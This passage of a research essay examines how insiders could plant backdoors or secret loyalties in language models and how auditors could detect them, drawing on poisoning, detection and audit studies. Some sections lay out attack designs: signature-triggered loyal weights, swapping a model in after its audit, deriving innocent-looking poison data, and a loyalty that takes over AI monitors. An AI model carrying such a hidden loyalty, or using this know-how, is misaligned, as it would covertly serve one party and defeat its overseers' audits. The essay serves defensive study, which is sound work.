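4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability ½. She has to say which. She can read the whole function and draw more inputs from the source.

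The trigger has to be random for the game to be fair. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in its account of the paper that an attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input where they differ. Either function could then be the honest one, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins with high probability if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples a learner needs to identify a function in the class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC. The defender labels a set of random inputs with the suspect function and trains a fresh function on them. She repeats this several times, takes the fresh functions' majority vote on the input she was given, and raises the alarm if it differs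 from the suspect function's answer. Inputs on which the backdoored function is wrong are so rare that most of her training sets contain none, and the fresh functions therefore learn the honest behaviour.

This method could catch the clerk's password, because the clerk picked it at random in the same way as every other reference number. The bank could label 100,000 new applications with the suspect model and train a fresh model on them. The chance that the clerk's number would appear among them is about 3 in 10³⁴. When an applicant with a poor income later uses the password, the suspect model approves the loan and the fresh model refuses it. That disagreement alerts the bank, even though it has never seen a trigger. However, the two models would also disagree on some honest applications. If they disagreed on 2%, the bank would get 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 applications.

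The method is less useful against other implants. A secret loyalty that affects one conversation in a thousand would show up in the training set, so the fresh model would learn it too. An insider could also choose an unusual input on which honestly trained models often disagree, and the vote would be weak evidence of what the honest model would have done. In the game, the trigger is random, so the insider can't choose such an input.

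Christiano and colleagues also prove a version for defenders with limited time. If an efficient program can learn every function in a class from random examples, to any desired accuracy, then an efficient defender can win the game for that class. Kaneko's theorem also uses a learner for the defence, but that learner has to learn the secret rule, and the attacker's success proves that this is possible. Here, the defender has to learn the honest model's behaviour, and there is no guarantee that an efficient program can do that for large neural networks. The bank's method might work well on a language model, but this result doesn't show that it will.

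Defence can also be easier than learning. In a decision tree with yes-or-no questions, about one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches any given leaf at depth 20. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf, so the defender checks how deep the given input goes. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a thousand reaches depth 20, so false alarms are rare. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. They have no comparable method for neural networks. They also give an example of a backdoored logical formula in which every part receives only common patterns of inputs, so a search for unusual patterns would miss the trigger.

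Their negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which can compute anything a neural network can. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then against some attackers an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The honest function in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works everywhere except on the trigger, writes in the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscates the result. Obfuscation hides that someone wrote in an answer. The punctured key gives no clue to the right answer, so the defender can't tell that the circuit's answer is wrong.

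Kaneko replies that an attacker limited to labels never gets to choose the function, so this obstacle doesn't arise for poisoning. That is right for a defender who has triggered examples. The negative result is also limited because it lets the attacker choose the honest function as well as the backdoored one. A company's honest model has learned to do useful work from data and is not an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The proof therefore rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but one may still exist for the models companies train.

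A defender who had the original key could easily win the game by computing the right answer for the trigger. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center suggested that defenders examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when the backdoor goes in. This advice is especially useful against poisoning, because the model can learn the clerk's number only from the training data, and the bank can keep a copy.

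## What an insider can control and would want

An insider can plant one of the proven backdoors only with access to the channel it requires, and has reason to plant it only if the payload is useful to them. The bank's clerk could edit application records and wanted certain loans approved. Staff at companies that train frontier models have much more varied access, and the payload that worries researchers most is one that makes the model covertly serve someone.

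### Four insiders

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, staff use smaller sets of examples and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An implant added at an early stage has to survive all later training.

| Insider | Open installation channels | Later training the implant must survive | Who or what might expose it |
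|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer in pre-training | Inputs and labels of training examples | The rest of pre-training and all of post-training | Data filters, dataset histories, colleagues who use the same data |
| Post-training engineer | Inputs and labels of fine-tuning examples, ratings of answers | Later rounds of post-training | Colleagues who read the dataset, logs of training runs |
| Someone who controls the starting weights or can write to finished ones | Random numbers or weights | All training for the starting weights, only later updates for finished ones | Recorded seeds, code review, checksums, saved checkpoints |
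| Senior executive or state-backed group | Potentially all of them | Little, if they can choose the last step before release | The people they have to instruct, recruit or deceive |

A pre-training data engineer has easy access to the training data but little control over how it affects the model. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning at this stage as "spray and pray", because attackers can't be sure that their text will get past the filters or influence the model as they intend. An engineer who runs the filters can add documents after the filtering step, but still can't be sure how those documents will influence the model. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoning at this stage is precise enough to produce a sophisticated loyalty.

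Someone who works on post-training is better placed to plant a backdoor. Most post-training data is private, so outsiders can't easily reach it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that it also gets less vetting than web text, because companies expect strangers to poison the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. An engineer can read the filtering code and write examples that will pass it.

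Lamerton and Roger needed only this kind of access to train the loyal models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. The models favoured a politician. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even where that meant political violence. In other conversations, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

The engineer who maintains the random number generator has the access needed for the white-box constructions of 2022, but a language model's training would probably break such a backdoor. An engineer who can write to the finished weights avoids that problem but has to keep the change from showing in the company's records. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers routinely log the loss, a measure of prediction error, for each saved checkpoint, so crude tampering shows up as a sudden jump. Replacing the weights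 with a carefully fine-tuned copy might cause no jump. They recommend guarding against that kind of replacement with checksums, short fingerprints computed from the weights, and a signature on every checkpoint. These measures don't help if the insider alters the weights before the company signs them, or holds the signing key.

Executives can often override such controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. But few executives could do the technical work themselves, and any engineer they instruct might report them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this protection disappears once AI systems replace the engineers. A chief executive could then direct the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal without any other person knowing. Forethought considers leaders within AI projects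 a greater risk than government officials or foreign adversaries.

Banerjee and Aarne instead rate states as the most likely attackers, and insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap because a state can recruit employees. It could have one recruit add the data and another approve the release. A state that is caught faces diplomatic damage and retaliation. An employee may face prosecution, although as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether US computer-fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

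Only the last two insiders in the table have the access that the known cryptographic constructions require, and they may have an easier option. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson considers three protections a company might have: auditing the finished model, preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. In January 2026 he suspected that frontier companies reliably did only the first.

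If he was right, an insider could fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal and swap it in after the audit. The company's datasets would contain no poisoned examples, and nobody would inspect the altered copy, so the insider wouldn't need an undetectable backdoor.

### Payloads

The backdoors with white-box proofs have limited payloads, such as the reversed decisions of the random-feature backdoor or the collisions in Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor. These would suit someone who wants to get a loan approved or confuse a picture-matching system, but influencing what a language model writes or does over months of work requires a payload that can do much more.

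A secretly loyal model serves an actor that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls its principal, which could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The 2026 research agenda on secret loyalties rates these loyalties by how broad a range of conditions activates them and how freely the model chooses its actions. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained are near the narrow end of both scales, since they acted on their loyalty only with certain users and took only one kind of action.

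Davidson describes three attacks that he considers potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research:

- **Always-on loyalty.** The model pursues a hidden goal all the time. When it helps to develop later models, it makes them loyal too.
- **Password-triggered loyalty.** The model pursues the hidden goal only after it sees a password. An insider puts the password into a codebase or a system prompt, and each copy of the model that reads it passes it on to others.
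- **Password-triggered obedience.** The password removes the model's safety training, and the model then follows whatever instructions come next. An insider could use it to plant a loyalty in future models, or to take over the AI monitors that might report the attack.

He finds password-triggered obedience much less worrying than the other two, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

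The theorems are least useful to an insider who wants a loyalty that is always active, because it has no secret condition that an auditor's queries could miss. If the model acted on its loyalty in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who ran 30,000 similar conversations would have about a 95% chance of eliciting at least one such action. She would still have to recognise the action as disloyal, and a capable model might notice the test and hold back. The proofs don't address either difficulty.

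Cryptography is more useful for a loyalty that a password activates, but it protects only the trigger. Nobody knows how to write a disposition such as "advance this person's interests" into a network's weights by hand, so the insider has to train it in. She could fine-tune a copy of the model until it is loyal, then build a combined model that uses the loyal weights when a message carries a valid signature and the original weights otherwise. The black-box proof for the signature check also applies to this combined model, because its outputs differ from the original's only on inputs with a valid signature.

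The second set of weights can be small. A common fine-tuning method leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin tables to each table of weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table, the thin ones might measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original table.

An auditor who reads the weights could defeat this design. She would find a signature circuit and a set of weights that ordinary text never uses. She could then switch those weights on without a signature and see how the model behaves. The insider could encrypt those weights and put the key in the trigger, but the model would then contain a large block of random-looking numbers and a circuit to decrypt them, which would be just as suspicious.

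A signature would still be harder to copy than a fixed password, which matters if the company logs what its staff and AI agents send to a model, since a colleague could find the password in the logs. A signature would help most with password-triggered obedience, because the insider gives many separate instructions. But a signed message that tells the model to start serving its principal could spread from one copy of the model to another as easily as a password.

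A secret trigger is practical only if someone can deliver it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a state that poisons a coding agent and has people inside the companies that use it. These people put a passphrase into their employers' code, which makes the agent start writing vulnerable software there. An engineer with a grudge who expects to lose access to the company's systems might be unable to deliver a trigger later, and would then have to choose a condition that occurs on its own.

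### The case for expecting poisoning

Many people at an AI company add training examples as part of their job. Doing so takes few resources and no unusual permission. Poisoning also builds on what a language model has already learned, such as who a prominent politician is and roughly what would help him, so the examples only have to teach it to favour him. Kaneko's theorem implies that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient program can learn, but a secret loyalty doesn't depend on such a rule.

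Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker may be able to plant simple backdoors and sophisticated loyalties by the same method. The same poisoning that gives today's model a crude bias might give a more capable model a goal that it pursues strategically. They also cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from data that contain neither, so a colleague who searched the dataset for the trigger would not find it.

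*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. It was a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training data.

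Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models but only 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

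The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

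These payloads are far simpler than a secret loyalty. Writing gibberish requires no judgement from the model, and the first person to trigger it would notice. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the behaviours "low-stakes" and says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training than to make it write gibberish.

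Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. The study shows that a data engineer could plant a simple rule in a model during pre-training, but not that a loyalty planted at that stage would last until release.

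Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help attackers relatively little, since their main difficulty was getting any text into the training set, not producing enough of it. That applies to outsiders, but an insider on the data team already has access. Needing only a small number of documents helps her because fewer documents are harder for colleagues to find.

The chance that a colleague notices the poisoned documents depends on the training stage. The largest models in the study were trained on about 260 billion tokens. If a typical document were as long as a poisoned one, that would be about 155 million documents, and a colleague who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. If the 250 were among 100,000 fine-tuning examples, reading 1,000 at random would give a 92% chance. A post-training engineer's backdoor therefore has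 less training to survive, but the poisoned examples have fewer others to hide among and need to look harmless even to someone who reads them.

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. An insider who knows the inspection methods can reduce that advantage by testing her examples against them first. Davidson suggests that companies might therefore have to keep details of their audits from most staff.

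### The case for planning against the best attack

Security engineers have good reason to plan for stronger attacks than the most convenient one, because attackers respond to defences. Suppose an insider thinks a poisoned dataset has a 90% chance of getting past her colleagues and the resulting model has a 60% chance of passing the audit, which gives her a 54% chance of success overall. She could instead use a cryptographic construction that no audit can detect, but it takes more access and more unusual work. She has only a 50% chance of planting it unnoticed, so she chooses poisoning.

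If better audits cut the 60% to 30%, poisoning succeeds only 27% of the time, and the cryptographic construction becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but as companies get better at catching poisoned models, a capable insider has more reason to use something else, so evidence about today's likely attack may not hold for long.

Some attackers would have the resources to plant such a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe states as having large budgets, previously unknown software vulnerabilities to exploit and teams that can work on a hardened target for a long time. A state can also hire cryptographers, and no single recruit has to understand the whole plan.

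Automated AI research could make such backdoors easier for everyone else to build. An insider with access to an AI system that matched human experts could ask it to design and build a cryptographic backdoor that would now take a specialised team. The difficulty of the cryptography would then offer the least protection once AI systems reach that level, which is the period that worries Davidson most.

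This argument has two weaknesses. First, a construction has to exist before anyone can build it with little effort, and nobody has published one that provably hides a loyalty in an ordinarily trained language model from an auditor who reads the weights. Automated researchers might find one, or they might find that none exists. Second, automated researchers would also help defenders. Davidson expects that by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, companies will more likely than not track all their training data in a tamper-proof way, partly because AI systems will have sped up the engineering. An insider who asks a company's automated researcher for a backdoor also leaves a record of the request in the company's logs, unless she controls them.

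The best available attack may be a more refined form of poisoning. Davidson proposes a test in which the attacker copies the model partway through training and fine-tunes the copy to be loyal. She subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights to find the change she wants, then searches for innocent-looking training examples that would push the original in the same direction. The company itself would then train the loyalty into the model, using data that would look harmless to a reader. Davidson offers this as a research question, not a demonstrated attack. If it worked, the attacker would need no cryptographic assumption, but she would also have no proof that the result was undetectable.

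For a company deciding what to fix first, the case for expecting poisoning is stronger. Insiders can easily exploit unrecorded data and unprotected weights now, whereas the proven constructions don't yet fit the models that most need protection. The opposing case is a good reason not to defend against poisoning alone, particularly for a company that expects a state to target it.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

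There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an insider putting an implant in a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real attack involves an outsider. They say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come closer in some respects. In May 2025 the company reported that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, not the model's weights, of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok had been bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users noticed within a day. Two months later, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended,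 and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions such a case without claiming that anyone planted the behaviour.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because a well-hidden implant would not be discovered. Any confirmed cases would also give a biased picture of the methods insiders use, since investigators are more likely to find crude implants than careful ones. For example, a dozen confirmed poisonings would show that insiders use poisoning, but would not rule out other methods.

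Controlled exercises could avoid this bias. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise them, with intelligence agencies testing the security of AI companies' systems and private firms trying to poison frontier models. Davidson outlines a similar contest in the laboratory. A defending team settles on its filters and audits, and an attacking team tries to plant the most harmful behaviour it can. If the attackers fail, they get more power, such as the ability to add large amounts of data at any stage, practise against the defenders' methods or read the weights during training. If they succeed, the defenders improve their methods and the contest starts again.

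The results would show how much access an insider needs for each payload. If attackers with only a post-training engineer's access could reliably plant a broad loyalty that passes the audit, few insiders would have reason to use cryptography. If they succeeded only when they could also write to the weights, companies should worry more about the few people who can. To learn which method insiders would prefer, the organisers would have to let attackers choose freely and penalise them for getting caught during installation as well as in the audit.

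Two technical results would also change which attacks most deserve preparation. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned examples. If a broad loyalty required hundreds of thousands of them, ordinary data review would catch many attempts, and an insider would have more reason to swap the model or edit its weights. The case for preparing against cryptographic implants would become much stronger if someone built a signature-triggered loyalty into an ordinary language model and auditors with access to the weights could not find it.

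## Traces left by poisoning and fine-tuning

No theorem guarantees that an implant is undetectable when an insider puts it into an ordinary language model by poisoning or fine-tuning. An auditor may therefore be able to find it if training left a trace she can recognise. A trace is a measurable difference that planting the implant causes in the model's weights, outputs or activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

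A statistical trace is an unusual direction or a group of outliers in the weights or in the model's representations of its training data. A representational trace is an internal state that differs between triggered and ordinary inputs. An auditor can look for unusual weights even if nobody has ever triggered the backdoor, but a representational trace appears only when the model processes a triggered input or something close to one.

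### Why training might leave a trace

Gradient descent changes the weights by adding up small adjustments from many training examples. The adjustments from unrelated examples point in many directions and partly cancel. If two hundred examples pair the same trigger with the same payload, their adjustments point roughly the same way and accumulate, so the weights may change a lot along a few directions connected with the backdoor.

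A backdoored model must also compute something different when the trigger is present, or it would give its usual answer. An auditor can easily find this internal difference if it is a large shift in one fixed direction, but may miss it if it is small or takes a different form for each input.

Whether a shift stands out in a set of examples depends on its size and on how many examples contain the trigger. Suppose ordinary activations have variance σ² in every direction, and the trigger moves them a distance *D* in one direction. If a fraction *p* of the examples contain the trigger, the variance in that direction becomes

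σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*².

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the poison shifts them by 10σ, the variance along the direction of the shift is 5.75σ², and a search for the direction of greatest variance finds it immediately. If only 0.1% are poisoned, the variance is 1.1σ², and chance differences between directions can hide the increase.

The spectral filter of Tran, Li and Madry searches training data in this way. The auditor needs the poisoned training set, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out, but not the original model, the trigger or a guess at the payload. A company can therefore use the filter if it keeps its data, but a customer who receives only the weights can't.

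The formula describes what happens if training produces a large shift, but nobody has proved that training must produce one. Many different settings of the weights can implement the same rule, and the obfuscated constructions show that some of those settings hide the rule. Gradient descent often finds simple shortcuts in the networks people have examined, which is a reason to look for traces but doesn't guarantee that any exist. Even a real trace may be hard to recognise without knowing how much honestly trained models vary.

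### Internal states when the trigger is present

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for a trace in the activations of "sleeper agents", language models that they had deliberately backdoored. They used linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random case in which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a random ordinary case more than 99% of the time.

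Some of the probes came from generic pairs of contrasting statements that had nothing to do with the trigger, so an auditor could build such a probe without the trigger or the original model. But she needed a rough idea of the payload, at least that it would be harmful. The probe could also react only when a triggered input arrived.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a harmless backdoor in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Fixed triggers made the models continue English prompts in French or German. The researchers, who knew the triggers, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly.

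The features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and adding some of them caused the switch without the trigger. An auditor who disabled a trigger-detecting feature might therefore leave the backdoor working.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested generic probes on another model, with less success. Other researchers had poisoned the human feedback used to train the model so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan built their probes from contrasting sentences, following Anthropic's approach. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not perfectly separate requests with the trigger from requests without it.

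*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* suggests a possible reason. In the models it covers, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal state towards the states that harmless requests produce. A probe for harmful intent could then rate the request as safer with the trigger than without it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also searched for the directions of greatest variation in the activations. This separated the triggered requests from 626 others when there were 313 triggered requests, but not when there were only ten. The number matters because, by the formula above, reducing the triggered share from 33% to 1.6% makes the trigger's contribution to the variance about 14 times smaller. In ordinary use, triggered inputs would probably be much rarer still.

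### Comparison with the original model

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as strange advice on baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. None of the 33 had a backdoor with a trigger.

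The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the average difference in the middle layer's activations for each of the first five tokens. Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the differences revealed its subject. When they translated the differences into words, the words for the cake model included "culinary". When they exaggerated the difference by adding it to the model's activations, the model answered an unrelated request for a joke with text about baking.

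To avoid relying on their own judgement, they gave these results to an automated auditor based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an auditor that had fifty prompts but not the results. Both auditors identified the details less often. The auditor with the results scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the one with only prompts did so for 1%.

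This method requires the original model, but not the trigger or a guess at the payload. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can improve its predictions during training by always favouring text about cakes.

They tested this explanation on three models by replacing the shifted part of the activations with the original model's values. All three then made worse predictions on the fine-tuning documents. Two made better predictions on ordinary web text, as expected if the shift helped only with the narrow subject of the fine-tuning. The third made slightly worse predictions on web text, but so did the same model when other parts of its activations were replaced.

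Zhong and Raghunathan instead subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and found the directions in which the difference most affected a layer's output. They kept 20 directions for each of two weight tables per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. Their monitor records the highest and lowest values that ordinary inputs produce along each direction and raises an alarm when a new input produces a value outside that range.

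False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more inputs. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is therefore at most 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this upper bound is about 0.26% at the millionth input.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, each with a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. For eight of them, the monitor caught at least 93% of the triggered conversations, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it caught 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the monitor's normal range.

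Having the original model was important to these results. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others. Measuring only how far the activations had moved from the original model's was also unreliable. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it caught 97% of triggered requests on one model and 12% on another from the same collection of poisoned models.

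The monitor can detect a backdoor without being given the trigger in advance or a guess at the payload, but only when someone uses the backdoor. At the bank, it might flag the first application that contained the clerk's password. It could not show before then that the model was safe to release.

### Searches without the original model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai need a clean model, but it can come from a different family than the suspect model. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but cannot learn a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and examines those on which the activations differ most. This resembles the defence by Christiano and colleagues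 that trains a fresh model on the suspect's answers.

One of their test backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by the amount of disagreement, then scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing groups related to the backdoor nearer the top. The ranking scored 0.78, while random orders averaged 0.18. An auditor reading from the top would soon have noticed the Harry Potter theme without knowing the trigger or the payload.

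The method did less well on a sleeper agent whose trigger was a fixed string, scoring 0.40, compared with an average of 0.17 for random orders. The string caused a disagreement about 15 standard deviations above the ordinary level, but an auditor would see this only if her prompts happened to include the string. Ordinary prompts can come close to expressing enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but hardly any would resemble the clerk's random reference number.

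The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expect any large collection to contain some. That is plausible when the trigger is a popular subject, but less so when it is an unusual condition.

The Microsoft scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues does not need the original model, or any other, for comparison. It prompts the suspect model with the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue under 510 different settings, to make it repeat its poisoned examples. The scanner picks out strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

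It then puts each candidate before a few ordinary questions and measures how the model's processing changes. A real trigger tends to have three effects:

- the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question;
- the output becomes more predictable;
- the answer departs from the one the model would normally give.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest combination of these effects and tests how each one changes the model's answers. For this test, the auditor needs some idea of the payload. For backdoors with a fixed response, the researchers measured whether answers to different questions became alike. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, they used a program that looks for vulnerabilities. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would need a way to recognise answers that favour someone. A loyalty with no fixed trigger might also leave no recurring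 string to test.

The scanner found working triggers in five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor, though one of those triggers didn't resemble the planted one. It also detected backdoors in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, which is stronger evidence because the sample is larger. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but this is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

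Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

An auditor can also start from the payload and search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what the model will do but not when, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for a change to the activations that makes the model perform the payload without the trigger, then compared that change with sparse-autoencoder features to identify the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

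| Method | Described by | Original model needed? | Trigger needed? | Guess at the payload needed? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | Tran, Li and Madry | No | No | No | The poisoned training data |
| Generic linear probes | Anthropic | No | No | A rough one | Triggered inputs while the probe is running |
| Average activation differences | Minder and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Ordinary text |
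| Weight differences | Zhong and Raghunathan | Yes | No | No | Triggered inputs while the monitor is running |
| Activation matching | Haselhorst and colleagues | No, but some clean model | No | No | Test prompts close to the trigger |
| Scanner for memorised triggers | Bullwinkel and colleagues | No | No | Yes, to confirm a candidate | A model that reproduces its poisoned examples |

Someone who plants a backdoor and knows which detector the auditor will use may be able to weaken the trace that the detector depends on. But in the attempt that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, this also weakened the backdoor.

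### Whether laboratory implants are unusually easy to find

Researchers often create a test implant by fine-tuning a finished model only on examples relevant to the implant. An insider would probably mix such examples into a much larger and more varied dataset. The traces found in the experiments may therefore come more from how researchers make their test models than from implants in general.

Minder and colleagues tested this objection and found strong support for it. They kept 40,000 documents about a false fact in the training data and added ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts substantially weakened the trace. With 40,000, the automated auditor's average grade was no higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject. With 80,000, exaggerating the difference between the models produced text that was hardly closer to the false documents than the models' normal answers were.

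The models still learned the false facts, but less thoroughly. In the smallest Llama model, the first 4,000 ordinary texts removed the trace almost completely and also reduced how well the model learned the false facts. Minder and colleagues examined models with ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found little or no readable trace. They conclude that their test models are poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

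The order of training may also matter. In another test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training. The differences then came from all of the chat training as well as the false documents, yet the automated auditor did about as well as before. A narrow final stage can therefore stand out against much broader earlier training. This is encouraging for an auditor who suspects a last-minute change, but the experiment didn't test poison that entered during pre-training and was followed by all the later stages.

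The objection is weaker for traces that appear only with the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoors on data that was 90% ordinary instructions, with the trigger in about 5% of examples. The triggers still raised disagreement to between 7 and 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level. Training on ordinary data makes a model less likely to lean towards the implant's subject all the time, but the model still has to react when it meets the trigger. Diluting the training data may therefore remove the easiest trace to find and leave one that an auditor can see only by trying the right inputs.

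Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for traces of rare topics in models trained on many topics. They ran a million conversations through three widely used chat models and had another language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each weight direction. For OLMo, whose training data is public, three of about a thousand directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. That topic made up about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled.

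Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples, but none of the descriptions mentioned it. A topic's share of the data therefore poorly predicts whether it leaves a readable direction. The Midjourney result also requires caution. All three models showed such directions on the same conversations, so some of the directions may reflect the conversations more than the training.

Both dilution experiments used far more concentrated data than an insider might need. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, which was roughly one in 600,000 for their largest models. By contrast, Minder and colleagues used data that was at least a third false documents, and Haselhorst and colleagues used data that was about a twentieth triggered examples. The results of these two dilution experiments may not hold for a share as small as one in 600,000.

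### Audits of secretly loyal models

The politically loyal models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* are closer to the implant that worries researchers most. Lamerton and Roger made them from Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using about 60,000 invented conversations. In some of them, the model refused to encourage an extreme act because the user did not hold extreme views or because the act would help a different politician.

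In new conversations that met the condition, each model showed its loyalty about 70% of the time. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. In ordinary chats, its outputs stayed very close to the original model's.

The researchers then gave auditors five levels of knowledge:

1. models can have hidden objectives;
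2. models can have secret loyalties;
3. the condition that activates this loyalty;
4. the politician it favours, but not the condition;
5. both the politician and the condition.

With only black-box access, the auditors tried five techniques, including direct questions, starting an answer for the model to finish, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses per model with each technique at each level. None of the responses at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model, also failed to reveal it at these levels.

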